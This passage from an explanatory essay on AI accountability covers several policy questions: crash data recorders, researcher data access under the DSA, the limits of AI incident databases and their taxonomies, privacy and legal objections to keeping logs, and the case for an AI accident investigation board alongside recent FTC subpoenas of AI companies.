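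The European Union instead regulates what cars record. Since July 2024, every new car and van sold there has needed a recorder that stores data from the seconds around a crash, including speed, braking and the activation of safety systems. The recorder may not store details that identify the car or its owner, and authorities may use the data only to research and analyse accidents. The rules are therefore better suited to finding out whether a type of system contributes to crashes than to finding out who or what caused a particular crash.

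The US audit trail for share trading records every order, whether or not anything goes wrong, and the EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets researchers request data on recommender systems without waiting for an incident. Since October 2025, researchers studying risks to society have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data or propose an alternative. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

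Researchers could use this route to request the results of TikTok's reported experiment with repetitive feeds, but a family could not use it to obtain one child's feed. Platforms may also resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Why incident databases count harms better than causes

Companies send most mandatory reports to governments in confidence, so outsiders rely largely on public databases. The AI Incident Database draws on news articles and submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor gathers news reports. Journalists can usually establish that someone was harmed, and where and when it happened, but they seldom obtain logs, model versions or tool records. The people who classify an incident therefore have to infer its technical cause from its reported effects.

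Pittaras and McGregor designed the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy for this problem. An editor records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure produced the harm. The editor marks each label as "known" or "potential" to show how firmly the evidence supports it. Under this scheme, the software's changing classifications of the pedestrian in Tempe would be a known cause, because the NTSB published them. A lack of training images of legs under a car would be only a potential cause of the Cruise car's failure to recognise the woman it was dragging.

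The distinction is useful, but two labels are too few to show how strong the evidence is. "Potential" covers both a suspicion that experts share and a guess based on a headline. The categories can also be too broad. Ezell and colleagues describe a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The cause listed in the database was "distributional bias", roughly an imbalance in the data. With better records, investigators might have found that the company's instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers had skewed its training.

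One car may crash because it misreads a stop sign and another because it brakes unexpectedly. A broad taxonomy could list both as collisions with the same technical cause. Simon Mylius has used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, which could help investigators decide what to check, but a model cannot recover evidence that the reporter never had.

Counts of harms depend partly on how editors count incidents, such as whether they treat 24 Waymo cars passing school buses as one incident or 24, and on what the press covers. Sidhu and colleagues also report that nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies to all its entries. As with carmakers' crash counts, a total can show that a kind of harm has happened repeatedly, but not how often it happens per use.

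Public reports remain valuable because companies' monitors miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of them.

### Objections to keeping and sharing records

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping complete logs. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and family quarrels, and a company that stores every conversation creates a target for thieves. Removing names does not fully solve this, because attackers can sometimes work out who wrote the remaining text. Companies can reduce the risk by deleting most logs after a short time unless there is an incident. But this works only if someone notices the failure before the logs are deleted, which is difficult when harm develops over months.

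The usual answer to concerns about trade secrets and security is sealed access, in which investigators examine the model on the company's premises or through a restricted connection and publish only their conclusions. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran journalists' tests on welfare records and returned only the totals. Sealed access keeps attack methods that others could copy secret, and it gives investigators far more information than a redacted report would. But the public still has to trust the investigators, so Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries. They also warn that the officials with access may lack the expertise to analyse the data.

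When a developer blacks out part of a safety document that California requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If Cruise had followed such a rule, readers of Exponent's report would at least have known what kind of explanation was missing.

Companies also fear that an honest report will be used against them in court. The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, that does not prevent a claimant from using the facts in the report.

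American aviation offers stronger protection. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. The scheme does not protect people who report accidents or crimes. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, but claimants can still use the underlying facts.

A law that protected only the analysis of a failure, and not the underlying records, would suit AI incidents well. It would encourage engineers to write down their doubts about a cause, and courts could still obtain the transcripts. Adam Raine's parents could not pursue their case without his conversations, so a law that hid such records would protect companies and harm victims.

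### A board for AI accidents

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board", modelled partly on the NTSB. The NTSB's inquiry in Tempe was broader than the reports that Cruise commissioned, which is a good argument for such a board. A permanent board could also compel evidence, build expertise, collect near misses and publish its reasoning, without deciding who should pay.

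Critics can reply that "AI" is too broad for one board. The NTSB already investigates cars and understands roads, but a team that knows language models may know little about welfare or hospitals. A board would also have to choose a few cases from an enormous number of complaints. Its recommendations might have no effect, like the NTSB's 2017 requests for better crash data.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022, could not issue subpoenas. In 2024 it reported on the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's servers. It found a series of avoidable errors at the company but could not establish how the attackers had obtained a crucial digital key. Microsoft had said that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the key's theft. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

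A new AI board would therefore need legal independence, the power to compel evidence and, above all, rules requiring companies to keep that evidence. The case for a new board is strongest for chatbots and agents, because no existing accident board routinely investigates them. For cars, giving the NTSB better data would make more sense.

The United States has no such board, so it relies on agencies with other purposes. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

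The FTC can therefore obtain internal messages that neither company would volunteer in a postmortem. These could show what managers knew about a fault and why they released the product anyway. But the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it has less reason to rerun a model or trace a behavior to the model's training. It may also keep most of what it collects confidential. The SEC's order against Knight Capital shows that an enforcement agency can publish a thorough explanation of a failure, but in that case the missing controls were themselves the violation. If the FTC's case is about what the companies told customers, the agency could settle without establishing why an agent went wrong.
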